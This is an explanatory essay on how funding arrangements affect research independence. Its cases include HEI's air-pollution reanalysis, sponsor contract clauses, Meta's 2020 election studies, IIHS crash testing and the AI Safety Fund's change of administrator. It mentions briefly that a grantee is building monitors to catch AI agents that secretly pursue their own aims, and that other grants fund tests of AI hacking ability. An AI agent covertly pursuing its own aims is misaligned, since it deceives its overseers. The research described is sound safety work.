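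In later research, Francine Laden and colleagues followed the Six Cities participants until 1998 and again found a link between fine particles and deaths, HealthDay reported. HEI published a longer follow-up of the Cancer Society study, in which Krewski and others covered 18 years and 116 cities, according to DieselNet.

Krewski and Richard Burnett, another member of the reanalysis team, also co-authored an earlier follow-up with Pope and colleagues. This is normal in science, since they now knew the data better than almost anyone. But Upton's panel had treated close collaboration with the original authors as a conflict of interest, so by that standard neither could have done a second reanalysis. A few critics were still claiming serious errors in the Cancer Society study two decades later.

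### When an opponent helps pay for the check

Both EPA and industry supported the reanalysis. If EPA alone had paid for it and chosen the team, industry could have dismissed the result as the agency checking its own work.

A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a disputed study is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A check run by its supporters might pass 95 per cent of sound studies but also 80 per cent of flawed ones, because supporters don't look very hard. A pass would then raise the chance that the study is sound only from 50 to 54 per cent. A check that its opponents helped to plan might pass 85 per cent of sound studies and 20 per cent of flawed ones, so a pass would raise the chance to 81 per cent.

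Letting industry run the reanalysis would not have been enough. Hardly anyone outside industry would have believed a result that contradicted the original findings, although a result that confirmed them would have been even more convincing. Because HEI was independent, either result could be credible. Early consultation on the plan also helped, because it gave people from industry a chance to object to the methods before anyone knew the results, and anyone who complained only afterwards would have had to explain the delay.

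### Clauses that delay or bury a finding

Most industry-funded researchers have no body like HEI between them and the company, so they depend on their contracts. In the late 1980s Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco agreed to compare Synthroid, a branded thyroid drug, with cheaper versions. Her contract barred her from publishing without the manufacturer's written consent. She found that the cheaper drugs worked just as well. *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA* recounts that Boots, which by then owned Synthroid, tried to stop publication. Dong withdrew the paper in January 1995, shortly before a leading medical journal was due to print it. It did not appear until 1997, and patients and insurers kept paying for the brand in the meantime.

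After a similar case, the University of Toronto and its hospitals banned contract clauses that let a sponsor suppress or censor results. Most American and Canadian research universities now allow a sponsor to delay publication only for a limited time, usually less than six months, and only to remove the sponsor's confidential information or prepare a patent application.

A loosely worded time limit can still let a company delay publication without ever refusing permission. Suppose the company has 60 days to comment on "any manuscript". If it sends its comments on the last day and the researchers change two paragraphs, the result is a new manuscript, and another 60 days begin. Four rounds take eight months, which may be long enough for a regulator to make its decision without the finding.

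| Term | Weak clause | What the sponsor can do | Stronger clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to publish | Researchers need the sponsor's consent | Refuse, or never answer | Researchers may publish whatever they find |
| Review before publication | The sponsor may comment on every draft | Restart the clock with each revision | One review with a fixed deadline, only for patents and confidential information |
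| Data | The sponsor keeps the data and supplies extracts | Choose what researchers see, and block a reanalysis | Researchers hold a full copy and may show it to an independent checker |
| Analysis plan | No plan, or a private one | Press for a more flattering outcome once the results are in | A dated public plan, with all departures from it reported |

Researchers also delay results themselves. *Industry-University Collaborations* describes a survey of more than 2,000 academic life scientists, in which 20 per cent had held back a publication for more than six months. Of those, 28 per cent had done so to slow the spread of undesired results, or about one in 18 of everyone surveyed. The figure covers both self-censorship and delays that sponsors imposed, and a better contract would prevent only the sponsors' delays.

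### Meta's election studies

The agreement behind the largest experiments on social media and politics was strong on three of the four terms in the table. In 2020 researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, approached Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University about studying the platforms' effects on that year's US election. Stroud, Tucker and 15 other academics formed the core of the outside team.

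In a study of Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 US election, academics proposed the questions and designs. Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor findings, according to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). The lead authors, all academics, had the final say over the text. The team registered its analysis plans in advance. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company. Meta staff outside the research team were not supposed to learn the results until a few weeks before publication.

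Three of the first four papers, published in July 2023, reported experiments on users who had agreed to take part. In one, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, the team reduced the share of content people saw from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups from 54 to 36 per cent over three months. Among more than 23,000 participants, the change had no measurable effect on hostility towards the other party or on other political attitudes.

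The project also had an official observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He sat in on about 350 online meetings, read emails and drafts, and interviewed people on both sides. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not think others should copy it.

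Wagner objected mainly that the academics never had the raw data on individual users. They could read the code and watch on a shared screen as Meta's staff ran an analysis. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One group of academics asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta refused. After a journal had accepted their paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used a different kind of network data, which another team on the project had. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

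Meta also influenced the research agenda. Some academics wanted to invent and test new features that might reduce polarisation, but Meta would not allow it. Its researchers recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and told Wagner that these were the least likely to find large effects. This order made practical sense because experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a top journal, and the academics agreed to it. As a result, the public heard first about the studies in which Facebook looked fairly harmless.

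The agreement did not cover Meta's publicity. Nick Clegg, then the company's president of global affairs, said the papers added to evidence that its platforms alone did not cause harmful polarisation. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* reported Stroud's reply that the papers did not support all of Meta's statements. The academics did persuade Meta to hold Clegg's statement until the papers were published. HEI would have published a commentary by independent reviewers with each paper, which journalists could have used to check Clegg's claims.

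### Sixty-three changes to the feed

Another of the experiments, run from 24 September to 23 December 2020, replaced Facebook's usual feed, in which an algorithm ranks posts for each user, with one that showed the newest posts first. Andrew Guess of Princeton and colleagues found that people with the usual feed saw 41 per cent less material from untrustworthy sources than people with the newest-first feed. The algorithm seemed to be protecting users from misinformation.

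But Facebook had changed the algorithm partway through the study. Around the election on 3 November, Meta introduced 63 emergency measures to limit false claims of voter fraud, and the paper did not report them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate set of Facebook data to estimate the measures' effect and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent after the election.

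Guess and colleagues had assigned people to the two feeds at random, so their comparison was fair for those three months. But for more than half of that time, the algorithmic feed was not the usual one. If the emergency measures cut untrustworthy material by 24 per cent from 3 November onwards, and affected only the algorithmic feed, then without them that feed would have shown roughly 32 per cent less of this material than the newest-first feed, instead of 41 per cent less.

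This is only an illustration, because the two teams measured untrustworthy sources differently and the emergency measures may have affected both feeds. Bagchi and colleagues also note that false claims about the election may have surged at the same time, in which case the effect of the measures was larger than 24 per cent.

Meta replied that it had been open with the researchers about the measures, which it had announced publicly at the time. Wagner said the academics had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Guess and colleagues answered that they had compared the newest-first feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and had warned in the paper that a different algorithm might give different results. They said their conclusions stood. The journal *Science* published the criticism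 with an editorial but did not think a correction was necessary, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

Meta had an obvious reason to change the feed, since false claims about the election were spreading quickly, and nothing suggests that it did so to improve the study's results. But the episode exposes a gap in registration. The academics had publicly committed to a plan, while the company remained free to alter the product they were testing. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knew it was being studied could do this deliberately. A contract could require the sponsor to log every significant change to the product during a study and give the log to the researchers.

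Bagchi and colleagues had no funding from Meta and did not show the company their work before publication, but they too used data Meta had supplied. Meta has not updated that data set since 2022, so nobody could use it to repeat their check for the 2024 election.

The same problem affects a later paper from the project, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026). The researchers removed most posts by repeat spreaders of falsehoods from some users' feeds for three months and again found no measurable effect on attitudes. In the University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies online misinformation, calls it good science but sees several limits. The emergency measures had already cleaned up the comparison group's feeds. A source counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's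 fact-checking partners had caught it at least twice, so the study missed any they hadn't caught. Twelve of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees.

Nobody can now repeat that experiment in the United States, because Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in April 2025. By contrast, Laden could test the Six Cities result by following the same people for longer, and other scientists can measure the air and count deaths without a carmaker's cooperation. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, argue that researchers' reliance on company data distinguishes social media companies from makers of food or drugs. A company that holds the only data can define a term such as "untrustworthy" as it chooses and supply only figures that fit the definition, and registering a plan does not prevent this.

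Heiss and Freiling would rather give researchers a legal right to the data. The European Union's Digital Services Act does this by requiring the largest platforms to let approved researchers study internal data on risks to society. Researchers no longer need an invitation from the company, but they still depend on the company to comply. Early reports found that many platforms read the rules narrowly and rejected or delayed applications without a clear reason.

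## Insurers as funders of crash research

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) can buy the cars it tests, so carmakers can't withhold their products from it as Meta withheld raw data from academics. It also needs no safeguard against carmakers' money, because insurers fund all its work. But insurers and their associations also hold 34 of the 35 seats on the board that IIHS listed in February 2026. Such a board would make almost any other research body look compromised. IIHS's main defence is that its funders lose money when people crash.

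### From handing out money to crashing cars

The three associations that founded IIHS represented 80 per cent of the American car insurance market. According to IIHS, when it became a research organisation in 1969, insurers told it to collect data on crashes and repair costs, and they chose William Haddon as its president. Haddon, a doctor, had been the first federal highway safety chief.

Until then, road safety work had concentrated on preventing crashes, largely by trying to improve drivers. Haddon also wanted to know what would reduce the harm once a crash had begun, such as a stronger car or a roadside without hazards. Carmakers disliked this wider research agenda because it made car design part of the problem.

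Airbags brought insurers and carmakers into open conflict. IIHS used crash tests to show that airbags worked, and highlights of the tests were shown to a congressional committee. When the federal government dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, the insurer State Farm sued. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the government and the carmakers' association, finding that the government had not justified its decision.

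Unlike HEI, IIHS takes sides on policy. In its own history, IIHS counts itself among the safety advocates who "lobbied for decades" for airbags, but in *Membership* it tells insurers that it does not lobby. The two statements may be compatible, since American tax law counts trying to influence legislation as lobbying, but not trying to influence an agency's rules.

In 1972 the insurers added a sister body, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which compiles claims from companies with over 85 per cent of the market. Claims include many small collisions that the police never record. HLDI found early on that small cars had higher collision losses than large ones, although people had expected small cars to be better at avoiding crashes. It later found that collision losses were 15 to 17 per cent lower for cars with electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control in a skid.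 Carmakers cannot withhold these data, because the insurers own them. However, access to the full data is a benefit of membership, so outsiders would find it hard to repeat HLDI's calculations.

### What an insurer gains from a safer car

An insurer sets its price before it knows how many customers will crash. Suppose it covers a million cars, expects each to cost $500 a year in claims, and charges $650. If safer designs unexpectedly cut the cost of claims by 4 per cent, the insurer saves $20 a car, or $20 million.

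When safer cars reduce an insurer's claims, the insurer cannot keep the saving for long. Its competitors insure the same cars, so one of them will lower its prices to win customers and the others will have to follow. Within a few years, most of the saving will go to drivers. If insurers earn a steady percentage of what they charge, cheaper claims may even eventually reduce the whole industry's profits. Insurers therefore have a real but partly short-term interest in safety.

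Insurers' interest in accurate information lasts longer. An insurer that thinks a dangerous car is safe will charge too little to insure it and lose money on those policies.

Neither interest would lead a single company to pay for crash tests on its own. Suppose a testing programme costs $40 million a year and saves all insurers together $200 million. A company with a tenth of the market that funded the whole programme would spend $40 million to save $20 million. If every insurer paid in proportion to its market share, that company would spend $4 million for the same saving.

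IIHS charges each member a share of its annual budget in proportion to the member's premiums for car liability insurance, so a new member reduces what the others pay. A company could still benefit from safer cars without joining. To discourage this, IIHS gives members claims data, software for identifying vehicles, and material they can publish under their own logos. New members pay 20% of the full rate in their first year and reach the full rate in their fifth year.

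IIHS's members together write 94 per cent of American private car liability premiums. Because it has so many members, IIHS is less vulnerable than HEI to the loss of one funder, though a few very large insurers probably provide more than half of the money. Membership is voluntary, and in its plan for 2025–29 IIHS calls keeping current members the "primary focus" of its work with the industry. A study that annoyed a carmaker would not put this funding at risk, but one showing that insurers treated crash victims badly might.

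### From a test to a rating

IIHS usually designs a new test after finding a type of crash that still kills people in cars with good ratings. It publishes draft procedures before the ratings begin, and its *Future test programs and supplemental information* includes 2026 drafts on whiplash and commercial vehicles. Carmakers can object or prepare, and they sometimes contribute evidence. The supporting documents include a Volvo report on the friction of a material used in a sensor.

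IIHS staff choose models mainly by their share of the market, although carmakers can nominate others, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2017). Staff buy the cars from dealers, so a manufacturer can't supply a specially strengthened one. If a carmaker asks for a test outside the normal schedule, it reimburses IIHS for the car. IIHS's David Zuby explained in Jalopnik's *How Your Car Gets Crash Tested* that the institute cannot retest every model each time it changes its award criteria. These repayments are too small to give a carmaker influence over IIHS, but carmakers will tend to nominate cars they expect to do well.

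After a frontal crash, engineers measure how far the structure has been pushed into the space where people sit. Sensors in the dummies record the forces on the head, chest and legs. Technicians put greasepaint on the dummies before the test, so that smears show what each dummy hit. A near miss counts against the car even if the sensors recorded nothing alarming, because a taller or shorter person might have been hurt. The final rating is good, acceptable, marginal or poor. IIHS's *Test protocols and technical information* contains the scoring rules, their past versions, and calculators that convert measurements into ratings.

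Carmakers run some of the tests that IIHS uses for its ratings. Under *Verified manufacturer tests* (2024), a policy IIHS revised in August 2025, a company redesigning a model that IIHS had already rated could submit its own results for most crash tests. A company new to IIHS could submit results only for the passenger-side small overlap test, and only after the car had earned a good rating on the driver's side in IIHS's own laboratory. IIHS did not accept carmakers' results for headlights or for the newer moderate overlap test, which includes a dummy in the back seat.

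For a crash test, the carmaker had to send video, photographs, measurements of the damage and the full sensor records. This evidence would make a result hard to fake, but it can't show whether the company had crashed other cars first. If a design had an even chance of a good rating in each test, a company that crashed three cars and sent in the best result would get a good rating seven times out of eight. Results for real cars of the same design vary less than that, so the advantage would be smaller and would mostly help models near the border between two ratings.

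IIHS destroyed the detailed data once it had settled the rating, so no one could reanalyze it later. That would be a serious weakness in HEI's field, but it matters less in crash testing because anyone with enough money can buy the same model and crash it again.

### The small overlap test

By 2012 nearly every new car earned a good rating in IIHS's original frontal test, in which 40 per cent of the car's width hits a barrier, but people were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS found that about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of these well-rated cars involved only the outer edge of the front, as can happen when a car clips a tree or the corner of an oncoming vehicle.

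The parts of a car that crumple to absorb a crash are mostly in the middle half of its front end. A blow to the corner can miss them, push the front wheel back into the driver's footwell and crush the driver's legs. In the new test, a car travelling at 40 mph strikes a rigid barrier with the outer 25 per cent of its front on the driver's side.

IIHS first ran the new crash test on 11 luxury and near-luxury cars. Claims Journal (2012) reported that two earned good ratings and one was acceptable. Four were marginal, including the BMW 3 series, and four were poor, including the Mercedes-Benz C-Class and Audi A4. IIHS's president, Adrian Lund, said in Michigan Public's *New crash test means getting IIHS "top safety pick" a lot harder* (2012) that most cars would need a redesign. A body that depended on carmakers for money would have risked its funding by saying so.

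About 10 per cent of the vehicles tested early in the programme were rated good and 40 per cent poor. By 2023 virtually every vehicle tested was rated good, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

Early on, carmakers often strengthened only the driver's side, which was the side IIHS tested. In 2016 IIHS tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one did well enough to earn a good rating on that side too. IIHS began publishing passenger-side ratings the next year, and most vehicles now earn good ones. This is strong evidence that carmakers respond to the test, but it also shows that they may do no more than the test requires.

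Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, examined whether the ratings predicted deaths. They divided the number of drivers killed in frontal crashes by the number involved in police-reported frontal crashes, then adjusted for driver age and sex, vehicle type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash.

| Small overlap rating | Driver's risk of death in a frontal crash, compared with a car rated poor |
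|---|---|
| Good | 12% lower |
| Acceptable | 11% lower |
| Marginal | 5% lower (not statistically significant) |

Federal records don't identify small overlap crashes, so the figures cover all frontal crashes. If small overlap crashes caused a quarter of the deaths, and a good rating reduced deaths only in those crashes, a 12 per cent fall overall would mean a fall of almost half in small overlap crashes. That is plausible, since IIHS's *About our tests* gives a corresponding figure of 46 per cent for the original frontal test, in head-on crashes between similar vehicles.

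Cars with good ratings also tend to be newer, and the adjustments did not cover their other safety equipment. Better airbags could make the rating look more protective than it is. Automatic braking could have the opposite effect, because it prevents many minor crashes, so a larger share of the remaining crashes are deadly. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005), a study of the original test, found that better-rated vehicles generally had lower death rates, but not in every group of vehicles.

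Teoh and Monfort both work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which has an interest in finding that its crash tests predict deaths. The insurers that fund IIHS have less reason to want a favorable result, since they would be wasting money on a test that didn't work. Outsiders can also check much of the result, because the ratings and the federal death records are public.

### The 2026 awards

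IIHS tends to make its tests harder once most cars pass them. For the 2026 awards, it tightened the rules on back-seat protection and automatic braking (IIHS, 2026).

| | Top Safety Pick | Top Safety Pick+ |
|---|---|---|
| Small overlap, moderate overlap and side crashes | Good in all three | Good in all three |
| Headlights on every version of the model | Acceptable or good | Acceptable or good |
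| Braking for pedestrians | Acceptable or good | Good |
| Braking for other vehicles, at up to 43 mph | Not required | Acceptable or good |

The braking systems must also be standard equipment. In 2025 a car could win the lesser award with an acceptable rating in the moderate overlap test, which now includes a back-seat dummy. By March 2026, 63 vehicles had qualified under the stricter rules, up from 48 a year earlier. No minivan qualified, mostly because of weak protection in the back seat.

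Carmakers can respond quickly to poor crash-test ratings. The redesigned Nissan Kicks first earned a poor rating in the moderate overlap test. Nissan changed the rear seat belts, and IIHS (2026) announced in October that Kicks built after June 2026 had earned a good rating and an award. Given the timing, the test very probably sped up the improvement.

### Tickets and repair bills

Some critics think insurers want tickets more than safety. The National Motorists Association, an American drivers' group, has long argued that insurers support strict traffic enforcement because they can charge more to drivers with tickets. In 2008 Barbara Langland-Orban and colleagues at the University of South Florida made a similar argument about red light cameras, which IIHS has encouraged cities to install.

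IIHS bases its case for red-light cameras on fatal crashes. It compared 14 large cities that had installed cameras with 48 that had not. The rate of fatal crashes caused by running red lights fell by 35 per cent in the cities with cameras and 14 per cent in the others, so the rate in the cities with cameras was about 24 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Langland-Orban and colleagues objected that the cities with cameras had started with a higher rate and still had a higher one at the end. This is a reasonable worry, since an unusually high rate often falls by itself.

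Later evidence from Houston was also unfavourable to cameras. Voters there chose to have them switched off in a 2010 referendum. The economists Justin Gallagher and Paul Fisher found that side collisions then increased and other crashes decreased, with no clear change in the total number of crashes or injuries. IIHS may therefore be too enthusiastic about cameras, but that doesn't prove that premiums are the reason. In many states a camera ticket doesn't go on a driver's record, so an insurer can't charge extra for it.

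Other IIHS work does not fit the critics' theory well. Its research led traffic engineers to lengthen yellow lights, which reduces the number of drivers caught running red ones. The institute also promotes roundabouts, where drivers cannot be ticketed for running a red light. HLDI found that state bans on texting and handheld phones did not reduce crashes, which weakens the case for more tickets. In *As Vision Zero hopes fade, a 5-year goal can help us reset*, IIHS estimates that cameras in the ten cities with the most deaths at traffic lights would save 78 lives a year, while pavements along a tenth of the urban roads that lack them would save 232.

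The complaint about repair costs has more basis in IIHS's history. Insurers asked IIHS for repair data when it became a research organisation, and from 1992 to 2010 it ran low-speed tests to measure the cost of repairing damage from minor bumps. But it has since stopped those tests, and none of its 2026 award criteria concerns repair costs. The current programme would therefore be a poor choice for insurers who cared more about repairs than injuries.

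### Harms that insurers don't pay for

An insurer pays what the policy covers, which can be far less than the harm. Many states require drivers to carry only $25,000 of coverage for injury to any one person. When it evaluates safety rules, the US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at more than $13 million. If a driver with minimum coverage kills someone, the insurer may pay no more than it would for a bad neck injury. If a driver dies hitting a tree, the insurer may pay little or nothing for that death, because liability insurance covers harm to other people.

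Insurers who looked only at their own costs would therefore study minor injuries too much and deaths too little. IIHS does study minor injuries. Neck sprains are the most frequently reported injury in American car insurance claims, and in December 2025 IIHS published procedures for a new whiplash test. But its small overlap test simulates the sort of crash in which a driver hits a tree, and its main goal is to cut road deaths by 30 per cent by 2030. Its staff evidently do more for public safety than their funders' immediate costs alone would justify. The insurers allow this, but their financial interest does not guarantee it.

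Vans and lorries are a clearer gap in IIHS's work. In its plan for 2025–29, IIHS acknowledges that commercial vehicles have historically been a minor part of what it does. Yet crashes involving large trucks or light vans killed 5,502 people in 2022, about 13 per cent of all road deaths. IIHS may have neglected these vehicles because its members are mainly companies that insure private cars, or because its ratings work by influencing ordinary buyers, who don't buy lorries. It has begun to correct this. In October 2026 it published crash prevention ratings for cargo vans and work pickups, many of them marginal or poor, according to Claims Journal's *Cargo Vans, Work Pickups Struggled in IIHS Crash Avoidance Tests* (2026).

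Pedestrians present a similar problem, because the person choosing the car is not the one it might hit. IIHS has found that vehicles with tall or blunt front ends are more likely to kill the pedestrians they strike. Its award criteria include braking for pedestrians, which also spares the driver a collision, but not the shape of the front end.

Car insurers have almost no financial stake in the health effects of exhaust fumes, because people with asthma cannot claim on passing drivers' policies. Research on these effects therefore needs another funder, such as the sponsors of the Health Effects Institute (HEI).

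### Does AI have a payer like this?

An insurer that covered AI companies against harm caused by their models would have an interest in finding dangerous models. So far many insurers have preferred to avoid the risk, and an insurer that excludes a harm from its policies saves no money when research reduces that harm. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

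In 2025 Armilla, a start-up working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy covering losses from chatbots and other AI tools that perform badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded in San Francisco, combines insurance for AI agents with an audit against its own safety standard. Its founders argue that insurers can encourage safer AI, as they encouraged fire and car safety.

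Insurance that requires an audit of the customer's AI agent is the nearest thing to an insurer-funded testing body for AI, but it differs from IIHS in who pays and whether testing is voluntary. IIHS tests cars without needing the manufacturer's consent, using money pooled from insurers rather than carmakers. A company that wants its AI agent insured pays for the cover and volunteers for the audit. The insurer has some reason to be strict because it will bear part of any loss, but it also wants the company's business.

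Even a pooled fund would probably concentrate on the wrong harms. HLDI can compare car models because drivers make millions of claims a year. The AI equivalents would be frequent, modest losses, such as a chatbot promising refunds that a shop doesn't offer. Suppose an AI model has a 1 per cent chance each year of helping to cause a $100 billion disaster, and its developer is insured for $200 million. The expected loss is $1 billion a year for the public but $2 million for the insurer, which would have no financial reason to spend more than that each year on removing the danger.

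One way to enlarge the payer's stake is to make companies share the cost of one another's accidents, as American law does for nuclear power. Owners of large reactors must buy private insurance and, if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, contribute to a shared fund. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants. A similar rule for AI developers would give them a stake in research on one another's models. However, they would still be paying for studies of their own products, and unlike car insurers, they would also profit from selling those products.

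## The AI Safety Fund and its change of administrator

The AI Safety Fund pays outside researchers to study products made by some of its donors. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in October 2023 with four philanthropic backers: Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt, the Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Together they committed more than $10 million. Earlier that year, the companies had pledged to the White House that they would help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* calls the fund an important part of keeping that pledge.

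The philanthropists made the fund less dependent on the companies, but some had ties to the industry themselves. Schmidt used to run Google, and he and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic in 2021. The announcement gave only a total, so outsiders could not tell from it what share the companies had contributed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts the total at $12 million, again without a breakdown.

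### Safeguards under the Meridian Institute

The companies hired the Meridian Institute, an American nonprofit consultancy, to run the fund. Meridian had worked on subjects such as climate, food and public health since 1997. It sold no AI and had other clients, so a grant that annoyed one developer would have hurt it less than it would have hurt a trade association. But it was still working for the donors and presumably hoped they would add to the fund.

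An advisory committee supported Meridian and was to include independent experts, experienced grantmakers, and experts from AI companies. Company employees therefore had a formal way to advise the fund from the start, whereas HEI bars its sponsors' employees from its committees. The announcement did not name the members or specify whether they could reject a proposal. In April 2024 the Frontier Model Forum mentioned one specific task for the committee, advising on further ways to share the funded research.

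The fund also had a conflict-of-interest policy. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), a request for proposals on biosecurity, required applicants to be eligible under this policy and to confirm that they could sign the fund's standard grant agreement. It linked to both documents but did not summarise them, so it did not specify whether an adviser from OpenAI had to withdraw when the committee discussed a study of OpenAI's models, how recently an applicant could have worked for a donor, or whether donors could see a paper before publication. The grant agreement would show how free the fund's researchers are to publish, just as any scientist who read the Betty Dong contract could have learned of its restrictions on publication.

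In all three of its calls that winter, the fund promised that critical views of its donors would not rule out an award. The wording is a little weak, because a reviewer could still mark a critic down, but it was useful to applicants, who could have quoted it in a complaint.

### What the fund would pay for

Meridian chose the first round's applicants by invitation. The fund gave 12 recipients a total of $4 million, an average of about $330,000 each, to develop new ways to test what frontier models can do and how dangerous they are. Inviting applicants is quick, and in 2024 few groups had the skills to build such tests. However, without an open competition, outsiders can't compare the winners with the losers, and there are no rejected proposals from researchers who weren't invited.

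The second round was open to all. The fund issued three calls, for technical projects lasting no more than a year.

| Call | Issued | Largest grant | What projects had to study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | November 2024 | $600,000 | Frontier models, their applications, or related tools such as software for designing proteins |
| Cybersecurity | November 2024 | $600,000 | Frontier models and their deployed versions |
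| AI agents and synthetic media | December 2024 | $500,000 | Frontier models and their deployed versions |

The restriction to deployed models, which had applied to the whole first round, was therefore looser for biosecurity. The suggested biosecurity topics included ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model and to make openly released models harder to tamper with. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity asked for realistic tests of AI hacking, forecasts of its effects, and studies comparing people with and without AI help. The fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents suggested work on verifying an agent's identity, spotting unexpected behaviour and labelling AI-generated media.

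These are sensible subjects, and applicants could propose others in the same fields, but all the projects had to be technical. A severe critic of OpenAI could win a grant to build a test of hacking ability, but could not easily have won one to study whether OpenAI keeps its safety promises or whether competition leads companies to shorten their testing. A donor would have more reason to fear those studies than another test, which it might use itself.

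The one-year limit is well justified because a three-year study of a 2024 model would have finished when hardly anyone was using it. But the limit also excludes some questions that need more time, such as whether a company's safeguards weaken over several generations of models. A researcher could study that in one-year pieces, but would have to win a new grant for each.

Reviewers scored proposals partly on their potential for use in real-world settings. This favours work that developers can adopt, because they are best placed to use a new safety test. No criterion gave credit for asking questions that developers would be unlikely to ask themselves. The fund preferred open publication and asked applicants who wanted to restrict access to justify it on grounds of safety or privacy. Restricting access is reasonable for a list of questions about dangerous viruses, but it makes the work harder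 for outsiders to check.

### Eleven grants from over a hundred proposals

The last proposals were due on 31 January 2025. The Frontier Model Forum awarded the grants in November and announced them on 11 December, so some applicants waited more than ten months for a decision on projects that had to finish within a year. It chose 11 of more than 100 proposals and awarded just over $5.2 million in total, an average of about $475,000 each.

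Four of the winners are universities: the California Institute of Technology, Morgan State, Illinois and Toronto. The others are mostly specialist nonprofits and small companies. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue their own aims, and FAR.AI is measuring the gap between models' defences and attackers' capabilities. The University of Illinois is assessing the hacking risks of agents that can operate a computer. None of the titles published by the Frontier Model Forum mentions synthetic media, although it was one of the areas in the calls.

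Two winners, SecureBio and Nemesys Insights, had already built tests with the fund's money. SecureBio made the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, and Nemesys wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. Funding a group again after good work is normal practice. But it also shows that this fund's grantees can reasonably hope for another grant, and researchers in that position may start to censor themselves.

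Several of the 11 projects could embarrass a donor. If the Illinois team finds that a company's agent is good at breaking into computers, the company may have to add safeguards or delay a product. Support for these projects is some evidence that the fund has not simply avoided bad news. It is weaker evidence than HEI's studies of low pollution levels, because AI companies also want to know about these dangers and run similar tests themselves. A project useful to regulators or the public but not to the companies would be a better sign of independence, and the list has no obvious example.

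### Meridian runs out of money

On 12 May 2025, after the second-round proposals had been submitted, the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was closing, though the Forum dates the announcement to June. Meridian blamed a shrinking supply of work and the funding climate for American nonprofits after recent policy changes. Its board chair said it was "out of runway". It planned to lay off most of its staff, transfer what projects it could to other organisations, and finish winding down by the end of September.

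Meridian closed for reasons that had little to do with AI, and nothing suggests that the AI companies pushed it out. Its closure removed the fund's main safeguard. The donors had made the fund's independence depend on one small organisation staying solvent, and neither the launch announcement nor the calls contained a rule about who would take over if it failed.

The AI Safety Fund announced on its website that the Frontier Model Forum would manage it from then on, praising the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match research spending to new safety priorities. A year earlier, the Forum had presented the administrator's independence as a virtue, describing the fund on its own website as "administered independently" by Meridian. That phrase is missing from the version of the page that replaced it, though the Forum still describes the research itself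 as independent.

It is unclear whether Meridian or the Forum picked the 11 winners. In its announcement, the Forum mentions only "a rigorous review process". Meridian had more than three months between the deadline and its closure notice, so its reviewers may have ranked the proposals before the Forum took over, leaving the Forum little to do except sign the agreements. If so, an outside administrator protected both rounds, and the change of administrator affects only the remaining money.

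### Who runs the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit, but American tax law classes it as a business association rather than a charity. Member companies fund it through fees, and a board of their representatives oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. The Forum says it does not lobby. To join, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models on a large scale, has a record of taking safety seriously, and intends to contribute to the Forum's work. These requirements exclude universities, consumer groups and regulators.

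The annual report lists six board members, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of the six companies, counting DeepMind as part of Google, gave money to the fund. Judging by their titles, at least four of the members work mainly on policy or public affairs. People in such roles may know a lot about AI safety, but part of their job is to protect their employer's reputation.

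Under Meridian, company and philanthropic donors were both at a distance from the fund. The companies now oversee the organisation that manages it, but the philanthropists do not, as far as the Forum's published governance shows. Mixed funding protects a research body partly because each donor can object if another misuses its position, but the philanthropists have already handed over their money and can't withhold it to support an objection.

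In 2023 the Forum planned to set up its own advisory board, with members from a range of backgrounds, to help guide its strategy (Frontier Model Forum). Such a board might have provided some outside scrutiny, but the annual report published two years later lists only the company board.

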